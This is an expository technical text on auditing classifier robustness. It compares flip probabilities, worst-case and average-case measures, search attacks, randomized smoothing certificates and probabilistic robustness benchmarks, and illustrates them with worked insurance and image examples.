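Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the label with the highest one. Comparing these probabilities can reveal changes that don't alter the label. If the probability of "approve" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same, but a slightly larger transformation would probably flip it. If it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the label flips, although the two labels were almost equally probable both times. Zhang's plots show that the probability of the correct class varies widely for some images as they shift by a few pixels.

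Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, define two score-based measures for Gaussian noise. The first is the average squared difference between the network's output on a noisy input and the true value. For classifiers, they use half the sum of the squared differences over all classes, so that a completely confident wrong answer scores 1. The second measure, also halved for classifiers, compares the noisy output with the network's output on the original input. With two classes, a fall in one class's score from 0.95 to 0.55 gives 0.16, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49, which flips the predicted class, gives 0.0004. Levene and Harris caution that robustness is uninformative when the network performs poorly on the original inputs, so they first compare its accuracy with published results.

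A score-based definition can also take account of how far the input moved. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, call a network f probabilistically robust if

Pr[ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − γ

Here x and x′ both come from the input distribution, the bars measure distance, and the auditor chooses k, r and γ. For nearly all pairs of inputs that are close together, the distance between the outputs is at most k times the distance between the inputs. This definition does not work for labels, because labels change abruptly. Two incomes on either side of the insurer's cut-off get different labels even if they differ by one cent, and the ratio of the label difference to the income difference grows without limit as the incomes approach each other.

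An outside auditor needs grey-box access to use scores, and scores are hard to compare between classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich decided against using them directly because networks differ in calibration, which is how well their probabilities match how often they are correct. For example, if a classifier always gives "approve" a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, its score can't change by more than 0.2, even if its decision flips on every input.

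As a compromise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the rankings of the top five labels, which depend only on the order of the probabilities. The distance between two rankings is 2 if the first and second labels swap, and 1 if the fifth and sixth swap. This measure detects some changes below the top label, but for a classifier with only two labels it gives no information beyond the flip probability.

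### Answers that vary between runs

The definitions above assume that a classifier always gives the same label to the same input, but language models often don't. They produce text by picking one token after another at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. At a temperature above zero, two runs on the same prompt can give different answers, so if the answer changes after a transformation, the transformation may not have caused the change.

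Suppose a language model approves an application with probability a and its transformed version with probability b. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs on the transformed version disagree with probability 2b(1 − b). A run on the original and a run on the transformed version disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

| a | b | Disagreement, two runs on the original | Disagreement, two runs on the transformed input | Disagreement, one run on each |
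|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 80% | 60% | 32% | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the top row, the transformation has no effect, but a naive audit would report a flip probability of 32%. The transformation's flip probability has to exceed a baseline, which is the rate at which two runs on the same input disagree.

Subtracting only the original's baseline can miss a change. In the bottom row, the transformation turns an even split into certain approval, but the disagreement stays at 50%. The auditor should therefore subtract the average of both baselines. The remainder equals (a − b)², which is zero only if the transformation leaves the approval probability unchanged. In the three rows, it is 0, 4 and 25 percentage points. Measuring both baselines takes four queries per pair instead of two.

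An auditor could also run each input many times and compare the most common labels. This removes most of the random variation but would miss the change from 80% to 60%, and an applicant who gets only one run would still face the lower chance.

### A permutation test for language models

Many language models answer in free text, where two answers can differ in wording but agree in content. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for whether a change to a prompt has shifted the answers by more than chance. It needs only black-box access and works as follows:

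1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the altered one.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together. Compute the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt, and of every pair with one answer from each prompt.
3. Measure how much these two collections of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum. The result is the effect size.
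4. Pool all 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new groups. Do this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of splits with an effect size at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

With k = 20 answers per prompt, for example, there are 190 pairs within the original answers and 400 pairs across the two prompts. If the alteration has no effect, the labels "original" and "altered" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any random split. If 9 of 999 random splits give an effect size at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%.

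The test shuffles whole answers rather than pairwise similarities, because each answer appears in many pairs, which makes the similarities correlated. It reuses the same 2k answers for every split, which takes much less compute than querying the model again.

If an auditor applied this test to plain labels, scoring a pair 1 if the labels match and 0 if not, the test would miss a change like the one in the bottom row of the table above, because about half the pairs in each collection would match. For labels, it is better to compare the share of approvals under the two prompts and keep the random splits.

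Rauba and colleagues added a role instruction, such as "Act as a doctor," before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to make no difference to the answers and four other roles (comedian, robot from the future, reviewer for a machine-learning conference, child) to change them. The table shows the number of roles with a p-value below 5%.

| Model | Medical roles with a significant change (of 4) | Other roles with a significant change (of 4) |
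|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |

Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models are less robust than larger ones seems too strong. Llama-3.1-8B, which they count among the smaller models, has the same result as GPT-3.5. Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt show no significant change, either because they are stable or because their answers vary too much for the test to detect a shift.

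The table also contains 72 tests, of which three or four would have p-values below 5% by chance. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of alterations tested. With eight roles per model, the threshold would be about 0.6%, and at least four of the seven significant changes under medical roles would no longer be significant.

The choice of embedding model matters even more. In a further experiment, whose main figures match those for GPT-3.5, the default embedding showed no significant change under any medical role, while three other embeddings showed significant changes under all eight roles. The doctor role's effect size was 0.21 with the default embedding, which was not significant, and 0.07 with another, where the p-value was below 0.1%. An auditor deciding whether "Act as a doctor" changes the answers would therefore get opposite results from these two embeddings.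 The comedian and child roles had the largest effects under the three alternatives. Rauba and colleagues emphasise that this held under every embedding, but with the default the comedian role's effect size was only 0.24, which was not significant and barely above the doctor's.

The p-value has a more basic problem. The test's null hypothesis is that the two prompts produce exactly the same distribution of answers. Adding words to a prompt almost certainly changes some token probabilities a little, so a sensitive enough test with enough answers would reject this hypothesis for nearly any alteration. A small p-value therefore shows that the auditor has detected a shift, but not that it is large enough to matter, and a large p-value may only mean that k was too small.

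Another of their experiments deals with models that are stable because they ignore the input. They asked models for advice on heart disease and made two kinds of edits to the patient's record: those that should not affect the advice, such as a new name, and those that should, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group. They then calculated how often the test detected a change in the advice for each kind of edit. A model that gives everyone the same advice would pass on the irrelevant edits and fail on the relevant ones.

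The best model depended on how many false alarms the user would accept, where a false alarm is a change detected after an irrelevant edit. Phi-3 responded to the largest share of relevant edits when false alarms were limited to 1% of irrelevant edits, and Mistral-7B did when the limit was 5%. Like the error-region definition, this approach requires someone to decide in advance which edits should change the advice, but one decision can cover a class of edits and nobody has to label each answer.

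## Worst-case robustness

The worst-case flip rate is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed transformation causes a flip. If S is the set of allowed transformations, then

W(h) = Pr[ h(t(x)) ≠ h(x) for at least one t in S ]

W(h) is an average over inputs x drawn from the input distribution, so the auditor needs that distribution. The formula contains no distribution over transformations, because a transformation that causes a flip counts the same whether it is common or extremely rare.

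If the auditor allows every change of up to 20 euros, W(h) is 1% for the first insurer and 20% for the second, twice their flip probabilities under changes of exactly 20 euros. The flip probability cannot exceed W(h), however changes are drawn from S, because an applicant whose classification no allowed change can flip has a per-input flip probability of zero.

A stricter definition would require that no input's classification flips. Every income rule with a cut-off fails this requirement. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a version, called global robustness, that lets the classifier abstain. The insurer could approve incomes from 30,020 euros, deny those below 30,000 and send the rest to a human. No change of up to 20 euros would then turn an approval into a denial.

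### Bounds from two sides

If S is small, the auditor can test every element. For whole-euro changes of up to €20 in either direction, that takes 41 queries per applicant, including one for the original. If S is very large or continuous, the auditor has to combine two kinds of evidence.

An auditor can search for an allowed transformation that flips a given input. Finding one proves that the input is vulnerable, so the share of inputs flipped in the search is a lower bound on the worst-case flip rate. The auditor can also try to prove that no allowed transformation flips the input. The share of inputs without such a proof is an upper bound. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 inputs, finds flips for 300 and proves that another 550 are stable. The worst-case flip rate on this sample is between 30% and 45%, because 150 inputs remain unsettled.

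A search that finds no flip does not prove that the input is stable. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, point out that black-box search methods generally come with no guarantee of finding a flip. A failed attempt to prove stability is also inconclusive, because most practical proof methods sometimes fail on stable inputs.

Published results usually give robust accuracy instead of a flip rate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define it as the probability that a classifier labels an input correctly and keeps that label under every allowed change. An input that the classifier labels correctly at first but not under every change must flip, while an input that it mislabels from the start may or may not flip. Therefore

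accuracy − robust accuracy ≤ W(h) ≤ 1 − robust accuracy

A search can miss flips, so it can only overestimate robust accuracy, and the left side remains a valid lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs with both a correct label and a proof. It can only underestimate robust accuracy, so the right side remains a valid upper bound.

### Searching for a flip

A gradient search starts from some transformation, calculates which small adjustment would most increase the classifier's error, makes that adjustment, and repeats. The search requires white-box access, unless the auditor estimates the gradient from many queries. A grid search divides the range of each parameter, such as an angle, into evenly spaced values and tries every combination. The simplest search, often called worst-of-k, draws k transformations at random and keeps the most damaging one. Grid search and worst-of-k need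 only queries.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared these searches on image classifiers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size in each direction. Their grid had 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations. The gradient search took 200 steps. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The last row is the accuracy on the original images minus the grid accuracy.

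| Images tested | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Lower bound on worst-case flip rate | 73.3% | 89.8% | 44.5% |

On MNIST, a random transformation lowers accuracy by 5 points and the grid search lowers it by 73. The gradient search does surprisingly badly. On CIFAR-10, its 200 steps cause fewer errors than a single random transformation. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's error against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks, where a search that always climbs tends to stop. On MNIST they also found large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction.

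Grid search works for rotations and shifts because they have only three parameters. It is infeasible for independent changes to every pixel, since even three values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image give a number of combinations with 1,466 digits. Gradient searches are much more reliable for small pixel changes, according to earlier work that Engstrom and colleagues cite. Casper and colleagues' argument that an auditor needs gradients to find failures is therefore strong for pixel changes, but not for rotations and shifts. An auditor with black-box access and 775 queries per image can find more flips from rotations and shifts than one who follows the gradient.

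Testing only the largest allowed angles could miss failures. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which a network fails often do not form one continuous range, so it may fail at a moderate angle and be correct at a larger one. A grid could also miss a flip that lies between two of its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used a finer grid of 7,500 transformations in some experiments, and accuracy fell only slightly further. A grid of several hundred points therefore seems adequate for these images, although it still gives only a lower bound on the flip rate.

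Rotating and shifting an image also pushes part of it out of the frame, which might remove the object. To rule this out as the main cause of the low accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture visible, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Grid accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

A classifier can become more accurate under random transformations while hardly improving in the worst case. When Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted images, its accuracy under random transformations rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its grid accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. After this training, its accuracy under the gradient search was 66.1%, almost the same as on the original images. An auditor who used only that search would have found no sign of a problem, although at least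 a third of the images were vulnerable.

A classifier that is robust to one set of changes may not be robust to another. An MNIST network trained against small pixel changes had a grid accuracy of 1.2% under rotations and shifts, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network.

### Robust accuracy on a public leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robustness to small pixel changes. It evaluates models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four searches (*VanillaBench*, 2026). For CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* counts 98 models from 2018 to 2024 in the category that allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

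*Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten entries in this category from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard. One of them, a large network, has an accuracy of 88.7% on the original images and 66.1% under AutoAttack, so its worst-case flip rate is at least 22.6%. *Auto-ART* calls its list the top ten but doesn't sort it by robust accuracy, so this network is better treated as an example than as the one with the highest robust accuracy.

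A better search can only lower these scores. Classifiers that seemed robust have often failed against stronger or better-tuned searches. Brau and colleagues therefore regard a classifier's success against known searches as weak evidence of robustness to changes nobody has tried.

### Proving that no flip exists

Queries to h alone cannot prove that no transformation in a continuous set flips the label. Even after a million queries return the same label, an untested transformation could change it. A proof requires further knowledge of the classifier.

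With white-box access, an auditor can in principle settle every case exactly for common types of neural network. However, Brau and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all instances. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (intermediate values), far too few for a task like ImageNet.

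A cheaper proof uses a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. If a change of length d in the input moves the vector of scores by at most L times d, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. Brau and colleagues show that no change shorter than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

can alter the label. With L = 1 and a difference of 0.6 between the top two scores, this radius is 0.42. The calculation takes one run of the network, once L is known.

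For an ordinary network, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives a valid L, but it is usually so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Developers can design networks with L = 1 and train them to keep the top two scores far apart, but this does not help an auditor whose client has already deployed a different network. Transformers, the design behind most language models, are also difficult to build this way because their standard attention layers have no finite L. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of the best older image networks.

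### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues get a proof from queries alone by building a new classifier and proving something about that. The new one, g, is a smoothed version of the base classifier h. It returns the label that h is most likely to give when Gaussian noise alters the input:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr[ h(x + ε) = c ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise ε in every pixel. To certify one input, the auditor proceeds as follows:

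1. Send h a small number of noisy copies of x, such as 100, and take the most common label, A, as the likely value of g(x).
2. Send h a much larger number of fresh noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how often it returns A.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p_A on the true probability of A. Cohen and colleagues use a method that gives a bound above the true value at most 0.1% of the time.
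4. If p_A is above one half, return the label A and a radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

No change shorter than R can alter the label that g gives to x. The radius is

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the second most likely label. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The procedure above simply sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a p_A of 60% gives a radius of 0.13, 90% gives 0.64 and 99% gives 1.16.

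The formula comes from asking how badly h could behave. Moving the input by some change δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the probability of A cannot fall arbitrarily far. Among all classifiers that return A with probability p_A on the old cloud, the one that returns it least often on the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this worst classifier, the probability of A after the move is

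Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − length of δ / σ )

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 90%, moving the input by 0.5 leaves A with a probability of at least 61%, so g still returns A. Moving it by 0.7 could reduce that probability to 45%. The worst-case probability is one half when the length of δ equals R. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed if the auditor knows only p_A and p_B.

The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the label A, the lower bound on A's probability is still slightly below 1, and the radius is about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies the limit is about 2.5σ, so using 100 times as many copies raises it by only about half.

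Cohen and colleagues certified a smoothed ImageNet classifier as both correct and stable on 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Its worst-case flip rate at that radius is therefore at most about 51%, subject to sampling error from a test set of 500 images. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 12%. A change of length 1.0 can turn one pixel value from 0 to 255 or change 1,000 values by 8 each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of that time.

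### Why the certificate does not cover the original classifier

The certificate applies to g, and h can behave differently. Suppose the insurer's classifier approves incomes of at least 30,000 euros, and the auditor smooths it with noise of σ = 1,000 euros. For an applicant with 30,500 euros, the classifier approves about 69% of the noisy copies, and the certified radius is 500 euros, exactly her distance from the cut-off. Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius always equals the distance to the boundary for classifiers with a single flat boundary, because smoothing leaves them unchanged.

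Suppose a programming error makes h deny every income from 30,490 to 30,495 euros. Only 0.2% of the noisy copies fall into this range, so the radius shrinks to about 494 euros. The certificate is correct for g, which approves every income within 494 euros of hers. But h denies her if she reports 10 euros less. A company that runs h therefore cannot use the certificate as evidence that h is stable, and an auditor cannot use it as an upper bound on W(h).

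If the company deploys g instead, the certificate applies, but every decision requires many runs of h. At one noise level, the ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain more often by altering images so that two labels are almost equally likely. The auditor has to decide beforehand whether a change from a label to an abstention counts as a flip.

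More recent work reduces the computation needed for certification by weakening the guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a test calibrated on unlabelled inputs. The test can wrongly approve an input whose label an attack has changed, but on average this happens for at most a chosen share of inputs. With that share set to 5%, the test approved 56% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14 using 51 runs per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 2,000. Because the guarantee holds only on average, any particular approval could be wrong.

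### Certificates for image transformations

A radius in pixel space is of little use for brightness changes or shifts, because even a small shift can change almost every pixel value. Korzh and colleagues certify a range of brightness levels or shifts by smoothing over the transformation's parameters instead of the pixels.

The method requires that applying a transformation twice has the same effect as applying it once with a different parameter. Brightness changes meet this condition, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Rotating a digital image does not meet it exactly, because two rotations interpolate the pixels twice.

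On 500 ImageNet images, Korzh and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 69% for brightness changes from −0.4 to 0.4. For shifts of up to 56 pixels, it was 49%, compared with 28% and 45% for two earlier methods. They could certify only 6% of the images when they combined shifts of up to 15 pixels with smaller changes in contrast and brightness.

The other 94% were not necessarily vulnerable. Korzh and colleagues explain that for some combinations the random variation is so strong that the estimated probability of the correct label often falls below one half, where their method cannot issue a certificate. Much of the gap may therefore come from the proof method. They also approximate parts of the bound numerically, so the certificate depends on the accuracy of that approximation. The certificate again covers only the smoothed classifier.

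### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet provide security. A certificate gives a distance from an input within which the classifier's label stays the same, whether or not that label is correct. An input that an attacker has already altered can therefore have a certificate, as can every input to a classifier that always outputs the same label. Brau and colleagues agree on this point.

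Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, but answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions. They support this prediction about users' behavior mainly by comparison with privacy technology, where a formal guarantee can be used as advertising.

Zargarbashi and colleagues' reasoning suggests a stronger reply. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most r, and the altered input has a certified radius of r. The original then lies within the certified region, so both inputs have the same label and the attack fails. A successful attack of length 0.3 can therefore only produce an input whose certified radius is 0.3 or less. A system that rejects every input with a certified radius of 0.3 or less would stop all such attacks, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

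Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant if the attacker's limit is known, but the label can still be wrong. *MRCert* (2026) describes how this happens in attacks that cover part of an image with a patch. If the classifier already mislabels the original image, the attacker's version can receive a certificate for the wrong label. An audit excludes these cases if it reports certified accuracy, not just the share of certified inputs.

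Real attackers may also use changes outside S. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of 0.5. Changing each of its 3,072 values by 8 steps out of 255 produces a change of length 1.74, well outside that radius. The certificate covers such uniform changes only up to about 2 steps. A rotation that a person would barely notice can also move the image much further than 0.5.

A certificate applies only to the exact network the auditor examined. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks whose training differed only in the random seed. Their certified robustness varied much more than their accuracy, and seeds that were better than average on one test set were not always better on a second. After a developer retrains a model, the auditor should therefore repeat the certification, preferably on new inputs.

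Cullen and colleagues warn that publishing certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who knows an input's certified radius can skip changes within it and concentrate on larger ones. They recommend giving only trusted users access to certificates. An audit report can follow this advice by publishing the share of inputs certified at each radius and withholding the radius of each input.

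## Average-case robustness and the measures in between

The worst-case flip rate counts an input as vulnerable whether one allowed transformation in a billion flips it or almost all of them do. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, object to this with an example of two points, where 1% of the inputs near the first get a different label and 99% of those near the second do. A worst-case audit gives both points the same result, even though an attacker has to search for a flip near the first and almost any random change causes one near the second.

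The per-input flip probability distinguishes them:

p(x) = Pr[ h(t(x)) ≠ h(x) ]

Here x is fixed and only t is random. The first point has a p(x) of 1% and the second has 99%. Han and colleagues report 1 − p(x), which they call average-case robustness.

In the simplest case, the noise is Gaussian and the label changes at a single flat boundary at distance d from x, so p(x) equals Φ(−d/σ). With σ = 1,000 euros, p(x) is 16% for an applicant 1,000 euros above the insurer's cut-off and 2% for one 2,000 euros above it.

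### The distribution of p(x)

An auditor who knew p(x) for every input could plot the share of inputs with p(x) above α for each tolerance α between 0 and 1. (This α applies to a single input, unlike the ε that limits the error of an estimate.) The main robustness measures all come from this curve. Its height at α = 0 is the worst-case flip rate, excluding flips that have probability zero. Its height at a chosen α above zero is the share of inputs that flip more often than the auditor tolerates, and probabilistic robustness is one minus that share. The area under the curve is the average of p(x), which is the flip probability μ(h).

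For the first insurer, 1% of applicants have incomes within 20 euros of the cut-off. Suppose they are evenly spread over that band and the auditor draws the change uniformly between −20 and +20 euros. An applicant d euros from the cut-off then has

p(x) = (20 − d)/40

so p(x) falls from one half at the cut-off to zero at the edge of the band. The share of applicants with p(x) above 0 is 1%. It is 0.8% for a tolerance of 0.1, 0.5% for a tolerance of 0.25, and zero from 0.5 upwards. The area under this curve is 0.25%.

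The worst-case flip rate can differ slightly from the share of applicants with p(x) above zero. For example, if an applicant has exactly 29,980 euros, only a change of exactly +20 euros flips her label, and a continuous draw hits that value with probability zero. Her p(x) is therefore 0, but the worst-case flip rate includes her.

With Gaussian noise, the worst case is uninformative. The noise can be arbitrarily large, so any income could turn into any other, and the worst-case flip rate of the income rule is 100%. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about the worst-case loss. The flip probability and the share above a positive tolerance are still meaningful.

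### Three bits, two rankings

The worst-case flip rate and the flip probability can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Let the input be three bits, with all eight combinations equally likely, and let the transformation flip one bit chosen at random. The first classifier copies the first bit. Its label changes exactly when the transformation flips that bit, so p(x) is 1/3 for every input.

The second classifier returns the majority of the three bits. For 000 and 111, changing one bit never alters the majority, so p(x) is 0. Each of the other six inputs has two equal bits and one that differs, as in 110. Changing either of the equal bits alters the majority, so p(x) is 2/3. The table adds a third classifier, parity, which returns whether the number of ones is odd, so its output flips when any one bit changes.

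| Classifier | p(x) | Flip probability | Share with p(x) above 10% | Share with p(x) above 50% | Worst-case flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1/3 for all eight inputs | 1/3 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 0 for two inputs, 2/3 for six | 1/2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Parity | 1 for all eight inputs | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying is less robust than majority by the worst-case flip rate but more robust by the flip probability. Copying's output flips with probability 1/3 on every input, while majority's never flips on two inputs and flips with probability 2/3 on the other six. The ranking by the share above a tolerance depends on α. Copying is worse for any α below 1/3, and majority is worse for any α from 1/3 up to 2/3.

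The worst-case flip rate also fails to separate copying from parity, although parity flips three times as often.

### From the average to individual inputs

A flip probability of 1% does not mean that each input has a 1% chance of flipping. It does limit how many inputs can be much worse than average. Markov's inequality gives

share of inputs with p(x) ≥ α ≤ μ(h)/α

If the flip probability is 1%, at most 10% of inputs can have p(x) above 0.1, because a larger share would alone contribute more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% to the average. By the same reasoning, at most 2% of inputs can have p(x) above 0.5.

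Conversely, if a share s of inputs has p(x) above the tolerance α, then μ(h) is at most s + (1 − s)α, because p(x) is at most 1 for those inputs and at most α for the rest. For example, if 5% of inputs have a p(x) above 1%, the flip probability μ(h) is at most 5.95%.

### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose that a classifier should withstand most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. They measure success by

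ProbAcc(α) = share of inputs with Pr[ h(x + δ) = c(x) ] ≥ 1 − α

where δ is a random perturbation and c(x) is the correct label of x. This is the corrupted-instance comparison, since it uses the correct label and not the classifier's own answer. For an input that the classifier labels correctly, the condition is the same as p(x) ≤ α.

Adversarial training searches for a damaging perturbation of each training example and trains the classifier on the result. This makes classifiers harder to attack but usually lowers their accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of this loss, so a classifier that is allowed to ignore them should lose much less accuracy.

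They prove this for a simple case with a linear classifier, two classes that are each a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. For any fixed α above zero, up to one half, the lowest achievable failure rate exceeds the lowest ordinary error rate by a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For α = 0, the gap does not vanish as d grows.

The reason is that a random change in many dimensions hardly moves the input in any one direction. With 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour image, 99% of random changes move the input less than 0.042r towards a given flat boundary, while an attacker can move it by the full r. The trade-off disappears in this setting largely because random perturbations become a mild test. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat.

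Allowing a small tolerance α₀ can also reduce the number of training examples a learner needs. For any small α₀, there is a set of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/α₀), while learning with tolerance α₀ needs only a constant number, the same as ordinary learning. The result doesn't show that such sets are typical. The logarithm also grows slowly as α₀ shrinks, from about 7 for a tolerance of 1% to about 20 for one in a million.

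The experiments are more informative for an auditor because they apply several measures to the same networks. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to 8 steps out of 255, and they sample 100 changes per image uniformly from that range. The table shows the share of images labelled correctly. DALE does best on most of these measures among the adversarially trained networks they compare.

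| Training | Originals | Average over random draws | At least 90% of draws | At least 99% of draws | Under a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The ordinary network scores better than the adversarially trained one on average and at a tolerance of 10%, but worse at 1%. The three-bit reversal therefore also occurs in real networks, even without an attacker. The new method scores best on all three random measures and worst under attack.

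At a tolerance of 1%, its lead over the best alternative is 5.65 points, slightly less than the "more than six" stated in the text. The lead is 1.8 points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 0.2 points on MNIST.

The first row also shows how loose Markov's bound can be. The ordinary network fails on 8.7% of random draws on average, so the bound allows up to 87% of images to have a failure probability above 10%. The actual share is about 14%, because many of the failures fall on the same images.

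### Inputs that are wrong from the start

ProbAcc can count a misclassified input as a success. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that labels the region around a data point correctly except in a thin spike that reaches the point itself. The point is misclassified, but ProbAcc counts it as a success because nearly every perturbation moves it out of the spike.

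The insurer's faulty program from the discussion of smoothing has the same property. It should approve every income of at least 30,000 euros but denies those from 30,490 to 30,495. If an applicant earns 30,492 euros and the auditor draws changes uniformly between −400 and +400 euros, only 0.6% of the changed forms remain in the faulty range. At a tolerance of 1% she therefore counts as a success, even though the program wrongly denies her actual form. Her p(x) is 99.4%, so she is one of the least stable applicants.

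Such inputs probably occur in practice. In the SVHN results of Robey and colleagues, one adversarially trained network labels 80.7% of the original photographs correctly and 85.6% of the randomly perturbed ones, so the random perturbations correct more of the network's answers than they make wrong.

Bungert and colleagues propose to count an input as a failure if the classifier mislabels it or if more than a share α of its perturbations get the wrong label. The modified failure rate is then a sum of two parts:

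error rate + share of inputs that are correctly labelled and have p(x) > α

They call the second part a probabilistic perimeter, because it measures how many correctly labelled inputs are close to the boundary between labels. They prove that for very small perturbations it becomes proportional to the length of the boundary, with more weight where there are more data. The insurance rule's boundary is a single income, so halving the change from 20 to 10 euros roughly halves the share of applicants whose label can flip.

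The modification also affects a claim by Robey and colleagues, who wanted a measure that runs from average-case to worst-case performance as α changes. They write that α = 1/2 gives the average for symmetric perturbations. This fails for plain labels, because an input that gets the wrong label on 40% of draws counts as 0.4 in the average error rate but as 0 in the share of inputs mislabeled on more than half of draws.

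Bungert and colleagues study a smoother variant in which the loss on an input x is p(x)/α, capped at 1. With their modification, the lowest achievable value approaches that of worst-case training as α goes to zero and the ordinary error rate as α goes to infinity. No value of α recovers the ordinary error rate without the modification.

An auditor who estimates p(x) from the classifier's own answers can avoid the problem by reporting the two parts separately.

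### A benchmark and its denominator

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven image datasets. They conclude that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose, and suggest that those methods may have little practical use. This seems to contradict the results of Robey and colleagues.

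Much of the disagreement comes from which images are counted. *PRBench* scores only those that the network labels correctly before the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping a wrong label is not meaningful robustness, and report that the code of Robey and colleagues did not exclude misclassified images. In support of their argument, they quote a work that assigns a misclassified input a robustness of zero, which would keep it in the denominator. But excluding misclassified images favours a network that gets difficult images wrong, because its score then depends on easier ones.

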